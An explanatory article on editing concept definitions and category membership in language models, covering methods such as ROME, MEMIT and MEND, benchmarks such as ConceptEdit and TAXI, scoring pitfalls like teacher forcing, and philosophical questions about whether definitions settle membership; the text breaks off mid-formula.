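# Editing concept definitions and category membership in language models

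## Concepts, definitions and model editing

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is a set of techniques for changing what a trained language model outputs on one chosen matter without changing the rest of its behaviour. It is usually used because some of what a model learned in training was wrong or has gone out of date, and retraining the whole model is expensive. Most research deals with single facts, such as who holds an office. A smaller body of work, nearly all of it from 2024 or later, deals with concepts. Researchers give a category name a new definition, or move something into a new category, and then check which of the model's other answers have changed.

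*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies edits that replace the definition a model gives for a concept. For example, the paper's starting definition of "publisher" is "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". A successful edit of this kind makes a model complete "The definition of publisher is" with "very tall building", words taken from the definition of "skyscraper". Before the edit, the model classed Victoria University Press, a New Zealand publishing house, as a publisher. Under the new definition, the press is not a publisher, because it is not a building. But the edit targeted the model's answer to one prompt, so only a further test can show whether its answer about Victoria University Press changed too.

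### Concepts, instances and kinds

In this literature, a concept is a name paired with a definition, which Wang and colleagues write as $C = (c, d)$. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) write a definition edit as $(c, d) \to (c, d^*)$, which keeps the name and replaces the definition. They leave out words with several meanings because existing editing methods would overwrite the old sense, whereas a dictionary would add a second entry.

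Both groups take their concepts from DBpedia, a public database that arranges categories in a tree. One branch, from the bottom up, is "military person", "person", "animal", "eukaryote" and "species". The American general Earle Wheeler is an instance of "military person", meaning a particular thing that falls under the concept. All military persons together form the concept's extension. A superclass is a broader concept that contains another, so "person" and everything above it on the branch are superclasses of "military person". The twenty instances that DBpedia supplies for "military person" mistakenly include an Indiana infantry regiment and a civil war in the Central African Republic.

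The tree also lets the experimenters choose how far a new definition is from the original concept. Wang and colleagues provide two replacements for "military person". Using the definition of "jockey" (someone who rides horses in races) is a within-superclass edit, because both concepts sit under the same top-level class. Using the definition of "settlement" (a place of any size where people live) is an across-superclass edit, because "settlement" sits under a different one.

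Three statements are easy to run together here, because English can use "is a" for each of them:

- "X is defined as Y." A jockey is someone who rides horses in races. This gives a test that works in both directions: whoever meets the condition is a jockey, and whoever fails it is not.
- "X is a kind of Y." A jockey is a sportsperson. This holds in one direction only, since most sportspeople never sit on a horse.
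- "This individual is an X." Earle Wheeler is a military person. Here a single thing stands on the left, where the other two statements have a category.

Subclass statements and membership statements allow different inferences. If military persons are persons and persons are animals, then military persons are animals. A member of a subclass also belongs to the broader classes, so Wheeler, a military person, is an animal too. But two membership statements cannot be combined this way. Rex is a dog, and the dog is a species, yet Rex is not a species. DBpedia avoids confusing the two relations by storing "subclass of" and "type of" separately. A language model has no such separate records to look up, so the only way to find out how it treats each kind of statement is to ask it about each.

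A definition edit changes the first statement and leaves the others to follow if they will. A category edit goes straight to the second or the third: *TAXI* (2024), a dataset for such edits, puts a subject in a new category and checks whether the properties that go with the category arrive as well. ("Concept editing" is also a name for steering a model's output towards an attribute such as a sentiment, the field in which Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, compare methods, and that sense is not meant here.)

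### From a definition to an edit target

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by adding one token after another. Nowhere inside it is there an entry for "publisher" that an editor could cross out. What the editor supplies instead is a pair, consisting of a prompt $x_e$ and a desired continuation $y_e$. In the worked example for *EasyEdit* (2023), the software toolkit that Wang and colleagues used, the prompt asks for the president of the US and the desired continuation is "Joe Biden". For a definition edit the prompt is "The definition of publisher is" and the continuation is the new definition. The edit then looks for parameters that make the continuation as probable as possible after the prompt:

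$$\theta_e = \arg\max_\theta P(y_e \mid x_e; \theta)$$

The formula is the same for facts and definitions, but the continuations differ a good deal. CounterFact, a standard set of factual edits, contains items such as changing the twin city of Wellington from Sydney to Sheffield, a one-word target. The definitions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark average 12.95 tokens and run from 3 to 45. A model's probability for a string is a product over its $L$ tokens,

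$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

so small errors compound. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would reproduce a one-token answer 95% of the time and a thirteen-token definition about 51% of the time. There is a difference of content as well. "Sheffield" names one city, whereas "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing" states a condition that people can meet or fail to meet. The training target contains the words of that condition and no example of anybody meeting it.

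### How the methods make the edit

The direct experiments on definitions mostly used four open models that are small by the standards of 2026: GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (2021, 6 billion), and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral (both 2023). Wang and colleagues made one edit at a time and restored the original model before the next.

All four are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, and two modules add to it. The attention module adds information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately, using two large matrices with a simple non-linear step between them. The weight edits described below mainly change MLP matrices.

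Fine-tuning is ordinary training on a single example. It computes the direction in which to change each parameter to make the target more probable (the gradient), then takes a series of small steps in that direction. To limit the damage elsewhere, the editing experiments change only one layer's MLP and stop early. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) distinguishes two versions. FT-L trains all of the target's tokens from the prediction at one position, while FT-M uses the normal training loss on each token of the target answer in turn. The difference should hardly matter for a one-token answer but probably matters a lot for a definition. Wang and colleagues use FT-M, while Niu and colleagues cite the earlier constrained fine-tuning from which FT-L descends. For within-superclass edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning gets 100% of the target tokens right in Wang and colleagues'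 experiments and 56% in Niu and colleagues', and the choice of version may well be the reason.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored single hidden states one at a time to see which ones recovered the correct answer. In GPT-2 XL, the restorations that helped were concentrated in two places. One, unsurprisingly, was just before the answer. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the MLPs contributed most of the effect. They therefore treated the second matrix $W$ of a middle-layer MLP as a key-value store that takes in a key vector $k$ representing the subject and outputs a value vector $v \approx Wk$ carrying its properties. The edit has three steps.

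1. Find the key. Run the subject's name through the model after a number of random snippets of text, and average the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. The result is $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model produce the new answer. A penalty term meanwhile holds the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, an odd safeguard when the purpose is to change what sort of thing the subject is.
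3. Write the pair into the matrix, disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. With $C$ a statistic of the keys that ordinary text produces, the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the new key retrieves exactly the new value. In a definition edit, the subject is the concept's name, here "publisher", and one vector at its last token has to encode the whole new definition.

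MEMIT extends this to many edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, compute the hidden state that the subject should have at the end of a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) and spread the required change across those layers. The first of the six layers supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. In each layer, MEMIT chooses the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, so it fits the new pair only approximately, whereas ROME fits it exactly. MEMIT's main advantage is that it can edit thousands of facts in a single operation, which doesn't help an experiment that changes one definition at a time.

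MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains a small second network to turn the raw fine-tuning gradient for one example, which tends to overfit, into a better update. A full gradient is too big to process directly, since one matrix may have 10,000 rows and as many columns. But the gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors, so the second network takes in those vectors and outputs two replacements, whose product becomes the change to the matrix. The network is trained so that the edited model gives the new answer to a related prompt, typically a paraphrase, while its outputs for a randomly chosen, unrelated prompt barely change. The original training pairs were mostly rewordings, but in principle one could also train such a network on questions about instances.

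A prompt edit puts the new definition in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Wang and colleagues put a line such as "Definition of military person: someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing" before each question. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more elaborate versions, which also retrieve worked demonstrations and add them to the input. The change lasts only as long as the text is there, but the model can read the new definition while it answers, which no weight edit allows.

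### Reliability, generalization and locality

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out three scores that most later work has adopted. In their formulas an answer is either right or wrong. In practice, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out, editing research has counted tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a target of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the score of the edited model is

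$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \, p_{\theta_e}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) = y_j\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Reliability is the average of $s(x_e)$ over all edits, with the same prompts that served for editing. Generalization is the average of $s(x')$ over paraphrases $x'$ of those prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write twenty, among them "When we talk about [concept], we mean".

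Locality compares the edited model with its former self. In the form that *HoReN* (2026) gives, it is the share of output tokens that agree when both models receive an unrelated prompt:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[z_j^{\text{edited}} = z_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

again averaged over edits. Whether the original answer was true plays no part. One of Yao and colleagues' results shows why the score is necessary. Fine-tuning GPT-J with FT-L on CounterFact gave 99.9% reliability, 97.5% generalization and 1.0% locality, which means that the edit had wrecked nearly everything else the test looked at. How hard the test is depends on the choice of unrelated prompt. After an edit that gives Michael Jordan a new sport, the MEMIT paper's example of a check is to ask what Kobe Bryant plays, a close neighbour. Wang and colleagues pick another concept at random,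 so that an edit to "military person" has to leave the definition of "bacteria" alone.

Scoring by the share of correct tokens can hide a serious error in a long target. One of the definitions in the benchmark reads "minor planet of the inner Solar System; not a comet". A model that got everything right except the "not" would still score about 90%. The formula for $s(x)$ also supplies the correct earlier tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}$ at every step, a practice known as teacher forcing, so one mistake cannot lead to the next as it would when the model writes freely. Yang and colleagues measured how much such practices raise scores on ordinary question answering, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the edited models wrote freely, decided when to stop and were judged on the whole answer, average reliability on the study's new dataset fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. *Generalizable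 Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) now treats free generation as a core test, but the three scores remain standard, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still reports them for definition edits.

None of the three scores tests whether the edited model still calls Victoria University Press a publisher. Reliability and generalization both test the definition of "publisher", and locality tests the definition of something else. General statements of what an edit should do also disagree on this case. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, requires the edited model to differ from the original on the edited piece of knowledge $k$ and agree with it on every other piece $k' \neq k$. Read literally, that means the model should still call the press a publisher, unless the press's membership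 counts as part of $k$. The 2026 paper on in-context editing extends generalization to any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, so a model that still calls the press a publisher fails by that standard.

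## What ought to change when a definition or a category changes

Niu and colleagues take a clear position on cases like Victoria University Press. Their principle is that when someone edits a concept's definition, the relationships between the concept and its instances should change to match. A model that has learned that a publisher is a very tall building should therefore stop counting the press as a publisher. The reasoning behind this is easy to reconstruct, though it has more steps than one might expect. For a concept $c$, a new definition $d^*$ and an old instance $t$:

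1. The edit gives $c$ the definition $d^*$.
2. A definition settles what falls under a concept, so a thing is a $c$ if it fits $d^*$ and not otherwise.
3. $t$ does not fit $d^*$.
4. Everything else about $t$ stays as it was.

Therefore $t$ is no longer a $c$.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, that the press is not a building. This was already part of the model's knowledge before the edit, but it must also remain true afterwards.

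### Pluto

The argument works well for Pluto. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet of the Solar System must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it moves among the many icy bodies of the Kuiper belt. So Pluto stopped being a planet and became a "dwarf planet", which under the resolution is not a kind of planet, despite the name.

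The number of planets fell from nine to eight, but Pluto's reclassification alone does not establish the new count. It also depends on the other eight bodies meeting all three conditions and on nothing else meeting them. Eris, which astronomers had found the year before and which is more massive than Pluto, fails because it, like Pluto, has not cleared its orbit. An earlier draft of the resolution lacked that condition and would have produced twelve planets by adding Eris, Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Some other answers change along with the count, since the outermost planet is now Neptune and the smallest is Mercury. Pluto's mass, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ kilograms, does not change.

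*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how editing and deliberate forgetting affect the rest of a model's knowledge, opens with Pluto as an example of an update that spread through textbooks and curricula. The example is unusually favourable, because an edit to a language model comes with none of the assurances that accompanied this change. Astronomers announced that they were changing a definition, and they wrote the new one as a list of conditions to settle disputed cases. They already knew Pluto's orbit, and nobody thought that the vote had changed it.

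### A new sense or a false statement

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The definition of island is" with "athlete who plays American football". A reader could interpret the resulting sentence in two ways.

The sentence "An island is an athlete" might mean that the word "island" has acquired a new sense, perhaps as slang. In that case, the geography doesn't change. Madagascar is an island in the old sense but not in the new one, so the right answer to "Does Madagascar belong to the category island?" depends on which sense the questioner has in mind. The sentence might instead be a claim that islands themselves are athletes. That claim is false, and someone who had to believe it anyway would have to conclude either that Madagascar is an athlete or that it was never an island.

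An edit is only a prompt and a continuation, so it doesn't specify which of these readings is meant. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of missing context. Its example is the edit "The Space Needle is in London", which comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. People use all of these to work out what a surprising sentence means and whether to believe it.

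Niu and colleagues exclude words with several meanings from their benchmark, but an edit can itself give a word a second meaning. If an edit adds a sense to "island", the word then has two senses, because every atlas in the training data uses the old one. A test question has a single correct answer only if we assume that the new sense has replaced the old one everywhere, including in the question itself. This assumption is coherent, and it helps the argument considerably, because if only a word has changed, the things it used to describe have stayed the same, as the fourth premise requires. However, a model might then fail the test merely by using the word in its ordinary sense.

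The choice of reading also bears on a case that Niu and colleagues set aside as too hard. A wheel is part of a car, so changing the definition of "wheel" might affect the definition of "car", but they know of no accepted rule for whether or how it should. Suppose that "wheel" now means "small boat". If only the word has changed, cars still roll on the same round objects, and a definition of "car" that mentions wheels needs rewording but describes the same vehicles. If wheels have turned out to be boats, it is hard to say what a car is. Real changes can be messier than either. People often explain "moon" as "natural satellite of a planet", and taken strictly, this would have left Pluto with no moons when it was reclassified as a dwarf planet in 2006. Astronomers went on calling Charon a moon and let the word cover the satellites of dwarf planets too, in effect adjusting a second definition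 to keep its instances.

### Whether definitions settle membership

The second premise is the central claim of the classical theory of concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the theory implies that every complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for something to fall under it. The stock example is "bachelor", which covers unmarried men and nothing else. Few other examples are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) mentions "knowledge", on which philosophers have written dozens of papers since 1963 without agreeing on a definition.

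The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more basic objection in *It ain't necessarily so* (1962). Suppose we discovered that all the cats there have ever been are robots controlled from Mars. If being an animal were part of the definition of "cat", we would have to conclude that there have never been any cats. Putnam thought we would instead say that cats have turned out to be robots. On his view, people use "cat" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar examples, and the description they associate with the word is a set of beliefs that may be wrong. Jerrold Katz disagreed, holding that the correct conclusion in such a case is that there are no cats. Putnam's argument concerns what we could find out, and *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a doctoral dissertation on the argument, uses this point to try to reconcile it with the view that cats are necessarily animals.

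Putnam (1970) points out in *Is Semantics Possible?* that a green lemon is still a lemon even if it never turns yellow, and that a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Lemons and tigers, like gold, are natural kinds, which exist in nature and whose members usually share some hidden structure. For such a kind, a new definition may be only a new belief about the same things. A person who came to believe that "a cat is a robot controlled from Mars" could keep every cat in the category and change their mind about what cats are made of, which is the opposite of what the four-premise argument concludes.

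How much this matters for the benchmarks depends on the concept. "Bacteria" names a natural kind, so Putnam's objection applies directly. "Jockey" looks more like "hunter", which Putnam accepted as meaning little more than "one who hunts". Artefacts are somewhere in between. He thought that even pencils could conceivably turn out to be organisms, but he allowed that people sometimes use a word as shorthand for a description, above all when they stipulate its meaning. So the second premise, like the fourth, is easiest to defend if the edit counts as a stipulation. Even then, the edit may not keep that status. The Encyclopedia of the Mind describes W. V. Quine's doubt about definitions, which is that they are "episodic". A sentence is a definition only on the occasion when someone adopts it as one, and afterwards it is one belief among others. In a language model, it is hard to see what would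 mark an edited sentence as a definition in the first place.

Psychologists criticized the classical theory for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit. Definitions are compatible with these findings but don't explain them. Prototype theory explains them better. It supposes that people compare a thing with a summary of typical features and count it as a member if enough of them match. But people don't judge membership by similarity alone. Most people, including children, think that a dog is still a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field has gradually come to accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and small theories about what makes a thing what it is.

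If so, a person could sincerely accept a new definition and apply it when thinking carefully, but still sort things by their resemblance to old examples when answering fast. Similarly, a language model's answer about Victoria University Press might depend on how much the press resembles other publishers, in which case rewriting the definition would not change the answer. This would explain the failure, but it would still be a failure, because how people or models classify things does not determine which classifications follow from a definition.

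### Definitions that overlap

It is easy to tell that an instance falls outside the new definition when that definition comes from a distant concept. For example, no general fits the definition of "settlement". It is harder for within-superclass edits, where the two concepts are closely related. If "military person" takes on the definition of "jockey", some old instances may still fit, because a soldier can also be a jockey. David Campbell won the Grand National in 1896 as a cavalry lieutenant and later became a general. If he were among the test instances, a model that still called him a military person would be right under both definitions. For Earle Wheeler, the expected answer is probably "no longer", but that depends on whether he was also a jockey, which can't be determined from either definition.

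Niu and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to keep only those edits in which the new description is irrelevant to the old name, and then reviewed the descriptions by hand. But a description can be irrelevant to a name and still be true of the things it refers to. For example, riding in races has nothing to do with the phrase "military person", but Campbell was a military person who rode in races.

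The paper's leading example, "gender", has the same problem. Its definition changes from a binary classification based on biological sex to a personal identity associated with psychological behaviour and biological sex. In the paper's illustration, male and female remain genders and non-binary joins them. But a model scores on Instance Change, the measure used for old instances, only when it denies that an old instance still belongs, so for this edit it would have to deny that male is a gender. Real changes of definition often add or remove some of a concept's members, but seldom replace them all at once.

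### Changing the thing instead of its category

Even if we grant the first three premises, we can restore consistency in a second way. If publishers are very tall buildings and Victoria University Press is a publisher, then Victoria University Press is a very tall building. This valid inference keeps the press in its category but revises a belief about it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, provide the vocabulary for this choice. They treat a model's knowledge as a set $\mathcal{K}$ of statements and write $\mathcal{B}(X)$ for everything that follows logically from a set $X$. Along with the edit $\mathcal{E}$, a reasoner needs a deduction anchor $\mathcal{A}$, the part of the old knowledge that it holds true throughout. The editing boundary is $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{E})$, which is what follows from the anchor and the edit together. Old statements that contradict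 the boundary have to go, and the new body of knowledge is whatever follows from the remainder and the edit:

$$\mathcal{K}' = \mathcal{B}\Big(\big(\mathcal{K} \setminus \{k \in \mathcal{K} : \neg k \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{E})\}\big) \cup \mathcal{E}\Big)$$

The new definition is consistent with either "the press is a publisher" or "the press is not a building" alone, but not with both together. What should change as a result depends entirely on the anchor.

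| Held fixed | Result of the edit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $p$ and $q$ both survive, and together they contradict the new definition |
| $q$ only | The press is not a publisher |
| $p$ only | The press is a very tall building |
| Both $p$ and $q$ | A contradiction, from which classical logic derives every statement whatever |

Liu and colleagues prove the general version. When an edit is consistent with each of two old beliefs but not with both together, an empty anchor and an anchor containing everything the edit does not directly refute both always lead to contradiction. Some anchor in between always works, but the edit does not determine which one. The fourth premise of the argument amounts to choosing $q$, which is sensible if the edit is about a word but much less obviously so if it is about the world.

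Liu and colleagues also tested how language models react when the anchor is unclear. They added a statement such as "A is located near to B" to the prompt, where A and B are cities in different countries, and asked which country A is in. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop in certainty appeared larger for models that reasoned better. Liu and colleagues treat this as damage caused by badly specified edits. It could equally be the right reaction, since a person who learned that two distant cities were neighbours ought to become less sure where those cities are.

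### The simpler logic of category edits

Category edits avoid some of these difficulties. An edit in *TAXI* does not define the new category. Suppose an edit makes a Labrador a kind of cat. The Labrador should gain properties that cats have and dogs lack, such as meowing, and keep properties that cats and dogs share, such as being a mammal. It should presumably lose properties that only dogs have, such as barking, and the test includes such properties among the wrong answers.

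This is the reverse of a definition edit, which is supposed to change a thing's category membership without changing the thing itself. A category edit is supposed to change the thing and leave the category alone. Here too, someone told that Labradors are cats could instead keep believing that Labradors bark and conclude that some cats bark. The expected answers also depend on properties that have exceptions, as Putnam's three-legged tiger shows. One of the dataset's examples turns a cobra into a dog, which should then bark and play fetch. It is harder to say whether it should also have legs, since a dog without legs is still a dog and cobras are well known to have none.

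### Editing as belief revision

Choosing which belief to give up is part of an old philosophical problem called belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. Hase and colleagues argue that model editing is the same problem and has inherited its unsolved parts. The classical theory, called AGM after its three authors, requires an agent to keep its beliefs consistent and, when it must give some up, to choose those with the least explanatory power and informational value. None of the many proposals for identifying those beliefs has won general acceptance.

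Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning, which deals in degrees of belief, as the best available standard. Applied to the press, it gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on what the reasoner believed beforehand. On learning only that $p$ and $q$ are not both true, a Bayesian's new confidence that the press is a publisher is

$$P(p \mid \neg(p \wedge q)) = \frac{P(p \wedge \neg q)}{1 - P(p \wedge q)}$$

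In an invented example, one reasoner is 99% sure that the press is a publisher and 99.9% sure that it is not a building, and treats the two as independent. After the edit, its confidence that the press is a publisher drops to about 9%. A second reasoner, with the two starting figures swapped, ends at about 91%. Both have followed the rules of probability, yet a benchmark with one answer per question would pass the first and fail the second. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs, and as of 2024 they knew of no editing study that had checked a model's prior beliefs when judging its conclusions.

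Another of their problems is that a single edit can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Definition edits often leave this sort of gap. If the press is no longer a publisher, the edit does not specify what it is instead, or what to call a company that prints and distributes things. Extreme edits are worse. Nobody can list everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese, and it is not much easier to do this for a claim that soldiers are places where people live. So the across-superclass edits, which are the safest for the third premise, have the least predictable consequences if one reads them as claims about the world.

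Category edits are difficult because belonging to a category often makes a property only more or less likely. Suppose biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate. Most people don't know how likely the species is to be venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree. If one group of annotators gives a high probability and another a low one, the average won't match either group's estimate.

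It is also unclear whether language models have beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues describe two possibilities without choosing between them. A model may simulate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit is meant to change. Or it may be more like a database, in which case whoever maintains it is responsible for keeping its contents consistent. A model may therefore fail to apply an edit consistently because the editing method is poor, because the model was never coherent, or because it is reproducing training text that still uses the old definition or category.

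They suggest testing edits in an artificial world simple enough to have right answers. They generated sentences from the public database Wikidata and added dependencies of their own so that, for instance, someone who attended a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. They trained a transformer on these sentences from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these targets. The method specifies what ought to follow from an edit, but only in a small artificial world whose dependencies are statistical regularities, not definitions.

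### What a benchmark can call correct

Benchmark designers have some good replies, the easiest of which is to state the intended reading. In *TAXI*'s human study, 19 people read an instruction to imagine that a subject belonged to another category, then picked out its properties. They chose the expected answer about 87% of the time, which is decent evidence that the answer key matches ordinary judgement, at least for edits chosen to be intuitive. But participants could tell from the word "imagine" what sort of exercise it was, and a weight edit gives a model no such hint. In a similar study of definition edits, researchers could ask people whether Earle Wheeler is a military person once "military person" means someone who rides in races.

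Another reply is to supply the missing context. Liu and colleagues replaced bare facts with short descriptions of events. For example, they had GPT-3.5 invent a story in which the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023 and takes up the piano in 2024. This makes it clear that the new instrument does not change her earlier years. They had first used GPT-3.5 to discard edits that could not happen as future events, about 7,000 of the 21,918 in CounterFact. They also included questions that the event leaves open, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, to which the right answer is "I don't know". A definition edit could describe an event too, such as a vote by a standards body, like the one on Pluto. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a description without enough detail still leaves some questions ambiguous.

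Niu and colleagues defend their scores as objective, yes-or-no checks of whether the structure of categories in the edited model has changed. The scores are objective in the sense that anyone who repeats the test will count the same answers as correct. But the answer key depends on a decision to hold the facts about each instance fixed. Researchers could instead report only how often classifications change when a definition does, without calling any answer correct. That would require no theory of rational belief, but it would also give no reason to prefer a high score to a low one.

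A fairer test might ask an edited model for the definition of "publisher", whether Victoria University Press is one, and whether it is a very tall building. The model is consistent if it no longer classifies the press as a publisher, or if it classifies the press as both a publisher and a very tall building, although the second result earns no credit under Instance Change. As long as the questions make clear that "publisher" has its new sense throughout, the contradictory answers are that publishers are very tall buildings, that the press is a publisher, and that the press is not a building.

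## Whether the stated definition changes

A model edited to redefine a concept such as "publisher" can score high on reliability, the share of target tokens it gets right, yet often fail to give the new definition when it writes one freely. For within-superclass edits to Llama 2 7B Chat, Wang and colleagues report reliability of 100% for fine-tuning and 92.5% for ROME. But when they let the model write its own definition after each ROME edit, fewer than half of the results were close to the new one.

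### The ConceptEdit benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ConceptEdit, takes its categories from an earlier dataset of 783 DBpedia classes, with up to 20 sampled instances of each. They dropped the classes that had no instances, which left 452 concepts under 22 superclasses, with 8,767 instances, or about 19 per concept. Most of the concepts are concrete, and abstract ones such as rules and emotions hardly appear.

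DBpedia has no definitions, so they took short descriptions from Wikidata, checked them manually and replaced the unclear ones. Some of the descriptions are not strict definitions. For example, "bacteria" is described as "Domain of micro-organisms", which is equally true of archaea.

Wang and colleagues picked the within-superclass and across-superclass replacements at random, which gives two sets of 452 edits. "Same superclass" is a loose condition because a superclass is the highest class in the tree. The superclass "species", for example, contains both people and plants. Where a superclass had fewer than five concepts, they drew the replacement from the whole benchmark, so a few within-superclass edits probably cross superclasses.

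Random replacement produces edits that nobody would want in practice. One changes the definition of "winery" from "facility that makes wine" to "group of people that play team handball". The advantage is that no model could have learned such a definition in training, so if a model gives it, the edit must be the cause. But random replacement also leaves the benchmark with few edits like the redefinition of "planet".

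Before editing each model, Wang and colleagues asked it whether candidate instances belonged to the category, to find ones it classified correctly. If there were none, they had the model generate one.

### Reliability and generalization

The table gives reliability and then generalization, in percent, for the within-superclass edits.

| Model | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | Prompt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
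| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 69.2 / 38.5 | 86.5 / 49.7 | 51.1 / 35.5 | 88.3 / 86.3 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 100 / 92.8 | 99.2 / 83.0 | 99.8 / 59.8 | 88.4 / 86.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) | 100 / 89.6 | 92.5 / 70.9 | 91.2 / 78.5 | 89.2 / 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 100 / 76.2 | 96.5 / 76.1 | 95.2 / 78.4 | 90.2 / 88.7 |

On the three larger models, every weight edit has a reliability above 90%, but every one scores lower when the prompt changes from "The definition of publisher is" to a paraphrase. MEMIT on GPT-J drops the most, from 99.8% to 59.8%. Prompt edits drop only about two points, presumably because the new definition is still in the input for the model to copy.

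Fine-tuning looks best overall, but its locality on GPT-J is only 57.9%, so the edited model changes about two-fifths of the tokens it predicts for an unrelated concept's definition. MEMIT's locality on the same model is 94.2%.

Reliability is almost the same whether the new definition comes from the same superclass or a different one. On the three larger models, the two scores are always within one percentage point of each other.

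### Perfect scores and old definitions

All these figures come from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words instead of its own. This raises the scores of even failed edits. Niu and colleagues used ROME to give "cyclist" the definition "set of episodes produced for a television series". The edited model still wrote the old meaning, "a person who rides a bicycle", yet it scored 37.5%. Almost any language model would guess "television" after "set of episodes produced for a". An unedited model would therefore score above zero, but neither Niu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report that score.

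A high score can also hide a serious error. A thirteen-token definition with one wrong token scores 92.3%, which is almost exactly ROME's average on Llama 2, so that average could come from a model that makes one mistake in nearly every definition. A mistake in the first word may matter more than one in the last, because the model may go on to write something else entirely. A good definition can also lose points for its wording. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the target is "a sports person that plays curling" and the model writes "sportsperson that plays curling", which scores only 85.7%.

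Their most surprising example has a score of 100%, yet the model wrote "the period during which organized baseball games are played" when the target was "the period of time when the sun is visible in the sky". A perfect score means that the model's most probable first token is correct, and so is each later one when the model is given the correct text before it. A model that always wrote its most probable token would therefore have reproduced the target, so this one must have written a less probable token at some point. Wang and colleagues do mention sampling, in which a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

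The two texts match for two words, "the period", and the edit had made "of" the most probable next word. The model happened to write "during" instead, and then went back to describing what is evidently a baseball season. The example suggests that sampling can reveal when an edit has, as here, taught the model one string of words but left the old concept in place.

Scores can fall even without sampling. Yang and colleagues had their models write the most probable token every time, and reliability on short factual questions still dropped from 100% to 61.1% under realistic testing for Llama 2 7B Chat after FT-M, the version of fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues used. They put instructions before each question, which by itself changes some predictions. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B (2024), adding instructions lowered FT-M's token score from 100% to 93.7%. They also let the model continue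 past the end of the answer, where it could add something false. On CounterFact, where the answers are very short, Llama 2's score fell only to 86.7%. They didn't test definitions, but a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

### Concept Consistency

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to let the edited model write a definition $g$ and compare its meaning with the new definition $d^*$ and the original $d$. The score is

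$$H(g, d^*, d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is close in meaning to } d^* \\ 0 & \text{if } g \text{ is relevant to neither} \\ -1 & \text{if } g \text{ is close in meaning to } d \end{cases}$$

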